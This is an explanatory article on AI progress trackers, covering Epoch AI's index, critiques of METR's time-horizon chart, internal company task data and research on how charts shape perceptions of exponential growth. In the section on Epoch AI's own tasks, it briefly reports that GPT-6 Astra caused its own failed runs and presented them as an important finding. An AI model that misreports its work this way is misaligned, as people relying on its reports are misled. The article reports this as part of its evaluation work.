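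Scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about capability. For example, at a slope of 0.1, models with capability 40 and 50 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 98.2% and 99.3%. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### Why GPT-5 is at 150

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Doubling all of them and halving the slopes would make no difference either. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose its zero and the size of its unit.

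*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, gave WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI rescaled these scores for the ECI so that the two models are at 130 and 150, which makes one unit in the paper about 24 ECI points. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the paper's scale and 15% higher on the ECI, so these percentages are not meaningful.

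ECI scores are easier to interpret alongside results on individual tests. Epoch AI put the original GPT-4 at about 126 on the index. That model scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, but only 1% on a mock version of a difficult American mathematics contest. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock contest and 25% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon METR measures.

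### When old scores change

In an early version of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had two scores, 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. By September 2026 it had a single score of 146.9, and its gap to GPT-5 had shrunk from 7.5 points to 3.1. That change equals almost four months of progress at the recent pace.

One likely cause is a rule Epoch AI introduced in early 2026. According to Aigazine, Epoch AI stopped scoring each configuration of a model separately in the index and began using the model's best result across all settings. Epoch AI had also added benchmarks and models in the meantime, so the effect of the rule alone is unclear.

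The scale fixes two models at 130 and 150, so if new results showed GPT-5 to be weaker than it had seemed, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would rise. OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.3 to 147.1 between the same two versions, which may be due as much to GPT-5's results as to its own.

The method changed again on November 4, 2026, when Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a Bayesian version (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Epoch AI now calculates a range of plausible values for each model and publishes the average with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their values, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

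An ECI score is therefore a poor reference point to memorize. The date of the score and the benchmark results behind it make a better fixed record, because they don't change when Epoch AI refits the index.

### How fast the index is rising

Ho and colleagues fitted the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 ECI points a year, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at that rate. The fit did not use release dates, so the researchers did not build in the roughly straight line over time.

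Google DeepMind funded the paper and employs two of its five authors, so a company whose models appear in the ranking helped develop the method. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI itself as an independent product to which Epoch AI has full rights. The ECI's code is public.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration by simulating benchmark scores in which progress doubled in speed on a known date. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities, choosing the bend date that fit best. With moderate noise, the method found the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, detecting an acceleration should raise that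 estimate only to about 40%.

In the real data, the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the doubling that Ho and colleagues had set as their threshold.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied a stricter test by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later models' results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warned that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models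 on the tasks.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, and the best non-reasoning models before them by 6. Its earlier analysis split the data by date instead of model type and found progress of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after.

Claude Fable 5 led the September data at 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 161.6. Their intervals each span about six points, so the order of the three is uncertain. No model released between early June and mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5. By the end of August the trend line was at 165, 2.5 points above its score, a gap well within the normal scatter around the line. By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top. Extending the September trend gives a score of about 168 for a new leader in mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to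 174.

### Are all points worth the same?

Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. Lewis thinks AI capability has no natural unit and objects even to the claim that equal gains are equally impressive. The scale's spacing comes from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose because it is conventional. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

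Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. Test designers convert people's ranks into points on a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by definition, not because anyone has found that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

Lewis acknowledges that the choice of curve hardly affects the overall picture. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so charts of the two look much the same. But the choice does affect claims about speed. Counting each point above 135 as less than half a point could remove most of the acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year without changing the order of any two models.

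Any such rescaling could shrink the lead that reasoning models had in late 2024 but not reverse it. In December 2024, the reasoning model o1 scored 142.7, and the best non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. The ECI is therefore better evidence that reasoning models moved ahead than that progress has since been 2.3 times as fast.

### Tests built for the models they measure

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that models still have room to improve on them. Test designers also aim for questions that separate current models from those expected soon. As a result, the mix of benchmarks changes as models improve.

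Lewis suggests that this could explain the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. On average, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the index came to emphasize the skills that were improving fastest, overall progress would appear to speed up.

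Growth in METR's time horizon sped up at about the same time, but Lewis doubts that this is independent confirmation. METR's very short tasks and its longer software tasks come from different sets, and models were moving from one to the other at about the time the trend steepened. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would produce a similar bend. Lewis says the evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive.

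WeirdML fits both explanations. Its slope is shallow, as Lewis's account would predict for a test without an acceleration. Epoch AI instead points to the test's unusual conditions (five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools), which developers had not been training for. Testing models from before and after 2024 on a broad range of skills that developers have not targeted would help decide between the two explanations.

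The index also counts each benchmark as one item, however many questions it contains. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions or answers. Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### One number for uneven skills

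Using a single score means assuming that a model good at one thing is good at others. Ho and colleagues found exceptions by comparing each model's scores with the scores predicted from its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A highly specialized model can get a low ECI even if excellent in its own field. Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

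The main argument for using a single number is that models tend to rank in a similar order on different tests. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

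These correlations partly reflect the passage of time. GPT-2 would score below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will correlate even if they measure different skills. The correlations are therefore good support for using the ECI to compare models from 2023 and 2026, but weaker support for using it to rank two models released in the same month, which may have quite different strengths.

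The single scale also fails when people are included. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering of the tests by difficulty can fit both. In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the method to four scales: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every group of people on scientific knowledge but still below experts on the puzzles.

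The four scales predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one scale did. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different answers until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the one before. The second assumption is awkward for a tracker because it could hide a slowdown.

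## Checking a tracker against real work

The ECI and METR's time horizon both summarize how models do on tests, and test tasks differ from most work. A test task comes with complete instructions, and a computer program marks the result. A programmer at a company may have to ask colleagues what a request means, avoid breaking code that other teams rely on, and meet a reviewer's unwritten standards. If models are much better at test tasks than at this kind of work, a chart can report test results accurately and still lead readers to badly misjudge how soon AI will do people's jobs or take over AI research.

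The gap probably widens as tasks get longer. A comment on the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained. So as METR looks for longer tasks that a program can score, it is choosing from an increasingly unusual subset of long tasks.

### Witkin's case against the METR graph

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper, in which Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, no other agents take part, few require the agent to conserve resources, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes little unless the agent acts on it. They also rated tasks of a minute or longer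 on 16 "messiness" factors. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

But Kwa and colleagues also found that, although messiness lowered the scores, success rose at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks.

Witkin's other main criticism concerns the human completion times. METR recruited workers mostly through its staff's professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. METR studied recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Contractors who were new to METR's own software were also far slower at repairing it than its regular maintainers. If a newcomer needs five hours for a task that a specialist could do in one, calling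 it a five-hour task exaggerates how much specialist work a model can replace.

Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. This point is weaker, because the fastest person on each task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate times everyone's average time. On a task that averaged four hours, at $60 an hour, the bonus was $240. Taking an extra hour earned another $60, so it was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points.

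Some models may have seen answers to HCAST tasks during training. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that had memorized a solution would seem more capable than it was.

METR did not comment before Witkin's article came out, but it concedes several of these points on its time-horizon page. There, METR says that its human times are probably too long, that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when scoring considers the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In its defense, METR points to the trend, arguing in its paper that even if the times were wrong by a factor of ten, agents would still be doing tasks that take people days or weeks within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the error would delay any given horizon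 by just under two years at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, or by one year at the recent pace of one every 3.6 months.

Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks than for short ones. Suppose the horizon has risen from four minutes to four hours, but specialists would need only 48 minutes for the four-hour tasks. The gain would then be 12-fold rather than 60-fold, and the doubling time would be ten months rather than six. However, the time people spent reading instructions inflates the measured times for short tasks most, which would make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, in which the doubling time hardly changed, also supports METR. Witkin's criticism is much stronger against a claim about what a model can do today than against the claim that models are improving exponentially.

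The 30% result is also old. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. The tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. Yet it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which success measures and information to focus on. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Models had become far better at hard tasks but still struggled with the kind of judgment that METR's original tasks rarely required.

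### What OpenAI and Google found in their own work

By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had published data on how AI performs on their own employees' tasks. Naam compared these data with time horizons projected from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also projected a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

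OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days before Naam's article, supports the basic point. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR estimates that recent models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person about a working week, which is 10 to 20 times as long. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI said that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

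The average covers large differences between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. In September, an earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, since a system that can do some tasks lasting days may still fail at most tasks lasting hours.

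Naam lists three objections to the comparison: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and some of the tasks may have been impossible.

METR's own figures help to test the objection about the ECI. Its 80% horizons are typically a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, so a 40-hour horizon at 50% suggests about 7 to 10 hours at 80%. That is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is close to Naam's 33-fold gap, so the ECI isn't responsible for that gap. But 7 to 10 hours is far below 26.7 hours, so the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps probably come largely from an inflated projection.

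If Anthropic was ahead, that could also explain part of those larger gaps, because they compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google used. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which concerns OpenAI's own models.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR checks its tasks for faults, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a file it has no permission to open. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed on 80% of them, whatever their length. The table shows how smaller shares would shorten the horizon. It assumes that impossible tasks are equally common at every length and that success on the others falls with length as it typically does on METR's tasks.

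| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 12.5% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would account for almost all of Naam's 33-fold gap, but not for the 10- to 20-fold gap at around 50% success.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of tasks that are impossible. On METR's usual curve, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of nearly half an hour, but Naam's ratios imply 12 minutes. The two figures would agree if about one task in eight were impossible, though vague instructions or missing files could have the same effect. Correcting for this shrinks Naam's gap at 80% from 33-fold to about 11-fold, similar to the gap at 50%. AI's horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks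 is therefore plausibly about a tenth of its horizon on METR's tests.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. However, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, which doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, suggests otherwise. On METR's usual curve, that increase means the horizon doubled about every four months, almost as fast as METR's own. Neither trend is very reliable, because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI says agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks, so the success rate could understate their improvement.

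Anthropic is largely missing from the comparison because it has published less data of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Newsroom America reports that METR concluded AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. Outsiders can't check that figure, though they can partly check OpenAI's, and Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

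### Tasks that call for judgment

METR has begun testing models on work that a program can't grade. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

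Although no design was useful, the models did improve. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Evidently, a design can clear METR's bar without being useful enough to adopt, so reporting only the new rating would make the models sound ready for the job. Reporting only that no design was useful would leave out a year of improvement.

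These tests are hard to turn into a long series. The judges' standards may rise as they see better work, and new judges may disagree with the old ones. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A tracker could limit the problem by keeping the old designs and having each new panel rescore some of them without knowing which model wrote them or when.

### Whether people work faster

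METR has also measured how much AI helps people. In early 2025 it gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The best models at the time had a time horizon of about an hour, so a model could score respectably on METR's chart and still slow experts down.

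In February 2026, METR published a follow-up, mentioned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), which estimated that developers from the original trial were now about 20% faster with AI. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer developers are willing to work without it.

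One solution is to compare models with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR could repeat this with each new generation and multiply the gains together. But a script's running time is easy to measure, so the result may not apply to messier work.

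### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI gave models the kind of work its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round.

That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't notice the mistake would also have drawn a false conclusion from the other results.

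In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, a single capability score, but they scored 82% and 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's work.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the result will be complete failure every year until no tasks remain. The test would be a more informative long-run record if Epoch AI kept those tasks in the total and reported how many it could hand over to AI.

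### What to publish beside the main line

METR already publishes an 80% success line, which should appear by default on the same chart as the 50% line. In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people were panicking over a chart that required only 50% success. A reader who sees "40 hours" next to "8 hours" for the same model will at least ask why they differ. Nguyen and Fithian recommend also plotting each model's chance of success at every task length, which would show how often it fails at short tasks.

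A tracker also needs a separate line for real work. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is a good candidate, because readers can understand it without a fitted curve. To make it comparable over time, the company or an outside auditor would have to give people a random sample of the same tasks, which would show how many were impossible. Judging the results costs much more than running a program, so a tracker's budget may only cover a few hundred tasks a year. That is enough to detect a change from 23% to 46%, but not to rank two similar models.

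The label on the main line should state the line's limits clearly enough that someone who sees only a screenshot understands them. It could read, "Software tasks with clear instructions, marked by computer. Length is the time a skilled newcomer needs." The label should not mention jobs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects that even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, people will still do the hard-to-define work between those tasks, which no tracker measures.

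## Drawing growth so that readers judge it correctly

A reader who understands what a tracker measures can still misjudge how fast it will rise. Suppose the length of task that AI agents can finish starts at one hour and doubles every four months. It grows by one hour in the first four months, so a reader who assumes it will keep growing by that amount will expect seven hours after two years. It will actually reach 64 hours, because it doubles six times in two years. The tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity will grow is called exponential growth bias.

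### How large the bias is

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants in one experiment gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds were below a tenth of it.

The mistake follows a pattern. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. People seem to notice that such a series grows by multiplication, but they multiply by too little. If the correct multiplier for each step is e^b, their guesses imply a multiplier of:

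α × e^(β × b)

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) explain in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that α here is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, someone continuing the series would multiply by 1.22 at each step. After five more steps, that person would reach about 400 instead of the correct value of about 22,000. The same values of α and β would put the AI task length at 2.3 hours after two years, even lower than the guess of the reader who only adds. This comparison is rough because the series in the 1978 experiment grew much faster, at least 2.7-fold per step.

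Wagenaar and Timmers also found that more data points made the guesses worse. They gave 128 psychology students the same curves as series of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as high as those who saw three, though the series began and ended at the same values. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the first few differences, which are smaller when the points are closer together. But the students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, just more willing to name a large number. A tracker that plots fewer models might therefore get higher guesses without improving anyone's understanding.

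People are also too confident in these guesses. In a laboratory experiment, participants overestimated how accurate their answers were and how well they could work them out with a spreadsheet (Levy and Tasoff, 2017, *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*).

The bias appears when people estimate interest on loans, where mistakes cost money. Surveys asked Americans how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly installments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes less each month. Using such data, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than others with similar characteristics. The bias may not have caused all of that difference, since the study was observational.

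People misjudge past growth too. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. If people make the same error about AI, they will remember the models of 2023 as better than they were, and a fixed record could correct that error.

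### What each axis shows and hides

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If someone draws the 64-hour example on a chart 64 millimeters high, the first year fits into the bottom 8 millimeters and the last four months take up the top 32, so the past looks flat and the latest growth looks explosive. This would be true whenever the chart ended. After another two years at the same pace, the axis would have to reach 4,096 hours, and the 64-hour point would be one millimeter from the bottom, so the rise that looked explosive in the earlier chart would look flat in the new one.

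On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth is a straight line. The rise from 32 hours to 64 takes up no more height than the rise from one hour to two, so a 64-fold increase can look modest. But a change in the growth rate is visible as a bend in the line. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's guide for policymakers, introduces METR's time horizons on a linear axis but switches to a logarithmic one to show that growth sped up in 2024.

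A logarithmic axis also helps when one series is far below another. METR's horizons for operating websites, for example, are much shorter than those for programming. On a shared linear axis, the website line would look flat along the bottom, but on a logarithmic axis the two lines would be roughly parallel, because the horizons are growing at similar rates.

### Reading a chart and forecasting from it

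The COVID-19 pandemic prompted several experiments on linear and logarithmic axes, because newspapers were printing both kinds of chart every day. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's total deaths up to April 18, 2020, on one of the two axes, chosen at random. They asked whether deaths had risen more between March 31 and April 6 or between April 6 and April 12. The researchers' summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), reports that 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident in their answers.

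Participants also predicted the total for a week later. The linear group's predictions averaged 63,429 and the logarithmic group's averaged 71,250, but the actual total was 54,256. Both averages were too high, probably because the epidemic was no longer growing exponentially, so this result does not show which axis better corrects exponential growth bias. One reader of the summary objected that all the questions concerned changes over a single week, which are easy to see on a linear axis. The researchers accepted that other questions might favor a logarithmic axis.

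A later experiment supports that objection. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed made-up daily case numbers for three countries to 95 Lithuanian students. In these data, the Czech outbreak was following the same course as Spain's, several days behind, while Finland's was smaller. The table gives the share of students who answered correctly.

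| Question | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which period did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Students described past growth better with a linear axis and predicted future growth better with a logarithmic one. Many students with the logarithmic chart read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. At first, computer science students did no better than foreign language students. A short lesson with example graphs reduced errors on both axes, and the computer science students learned more from it.

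Other forecasting experiments support using a logarithmic axis. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the case count on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most when a linear axis ran to 10,000, as it would if the chart also had to fit a more advanced outbreak. Extending a logarithmic axis in the same way did not change their guesses. But when the linear axis fitted the data, their guesses were about as accurate as with the logarithmic one for most of the faster-growing outbreaks. The volunteers had also received a briefing on logarithmic axes, which newspaper readers seldom get.

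*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the points were noisy. Using a logarithmic axis or replacing the points with a smooth curve reduced the error. AI charts are usually noisy, because models released in the same month can differ greatly. Drawing the fitted curve through the points would probably help readers see the growth. However, it also commits the tracker to a view of the curve's shape, which some researchers dispute.

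### Worry and support for policy

The evidence that the choice of axis changes opinions is much weaker. In the experiment by Romano and colleagues, people who saw the linear chart were slightly more worried about the health crisis, but a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the axis had no effect. The two groups hardly differed in their support for closing businesses or for a tax to pay for masks, in how long they wanted closures to last, or in how often they would wear a mask.

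Romano and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the axis changes policy preferences, because differences appeared on all four questions after they added statistical controls. But they controlled for how well participants understood the chart, which the axis strongly affected, and for how worried participants were, which it may have affected. Adjusting for a result of the treatment can create a difference that the treatment did not cause. Because the researchers assigned the charts at random, the comparison without controls is more trustworthy, and it shows no clear effect on policy views. They do cite another American experiment, by Ryan and Evers, in which the axis affected policy preferences.

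*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 2,500 people in Canada saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. All three groups gave essentially the same answers when asked whether they supported the instruction to stay home and when they expected to return to work. Support was already high, with 54% of respondents choosing the top score of 10, so a chart had little room to raise it. Sevi and colleagues suggest that Canadians had either made up their minds or already seen plenty of similar charts. Neither explanation is likely to apply as strongly to AI trackers, which most people have probably never seen.

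Explaining the growth seems to work better than changing the axis. In their second study, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people forget how the spread speeds up, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Compared with a control group, these participants estimated past growth more accurately and supported social distancing more (p = 0.019).

In their third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and that cases doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. One group first guessed the number at four intermediate points, three days apart. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's, and its members supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly (p = 0.024). The p-values mean that chance is an unlikely explanation for the increases in support, but they do not measure the size of those increases.

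Earlier research had found that working step by step did not help. It probably helped in this study because each step matched the doubling time, so participants only had to double the previous number. A tracker could make use of this by printing the value at each doubling: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours.

### Doubling times and dates

The wording of a growth rate matters as well. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, that a country had 974 cases of a disease. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others read that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Either way, there would be about a million cases after 30 days.

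Students given the doubling time estimated the growth much better than those given the percentage, but 67% of them still guessed too low, compared with 90% of those given the percentage. The median guess was 256,000 with the doubling time and 15,000 with the percentage.

Asking for the time instead of the number of cases helped more. When Schonger and Sele asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days with either wording. Only 21% of the students given the doubling time thought it would take longer.

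The students also estimated the benefit of measures that would lengthen the doubling time to eight days. The measures would prevent about 984,000 cases over the 30 days, but the median student given doubling times guessed 82,000. When asked instead how much time the measures would gain before the millionth case, the median student correctly said 50 days.

For AI, this favors "doubles every four months" over "grows by 700% a year", although the rates are the same. Trackers often use forms such as "eightfold a year", which Schonger and Sele did not test. The result also favors giving a date for a meaningful threshold. In the opening example, agents would reach a 40-hour working week after about 21 months, or about 43 months if the doubling time lengthened to eight months. People may find that 22-month delay easier to grasp than a difference in hours.

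Another approach is to invert the series so that progress appears as falling numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people misjudged exponential change much less when the numbers fell than when they rose. With falling numbers, about a quarter of participants answered correctly. An AI tracker could plot the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. On a linear axis, however, the line would soon be too close to zero to show further gains. If the cost fell from $100 to $1 and then to one cent, the second hundredfold drop would be invisible.

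### Yes-or-no events

The idea that yes-or-no data affects how people perceive climate change first came from observations about a lake in Princeton, New Jersey. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, found that residents felt a loss because the lake now rarely froze hard enough for skating. The town had no dramatic floods or fires, but people could see that something had changed.

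In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a fictional town where people skated on the lake in winter. One group saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends. On a scale of 1 to 10, the group shown the lake-freeze data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average and the temperature group at 6.6, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real records from five lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

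Across the 799 participants, the effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. That is a moderate effect for such a simple change, but the researchers measured only perceptions and did not test whether people act differently.

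Liu and colleagues think the lake graph works by creating an "illusion" of sudden shifts. In a follow-up, 73% of people who saw yes-or-no data noticed a point where the pattern changed, compared with 56% of those who saw continuous data. The yes-or-no group also agreed more about when the change happened. The graph may also work because people care more about skating than about an average temperature, or because they find it easier to read.

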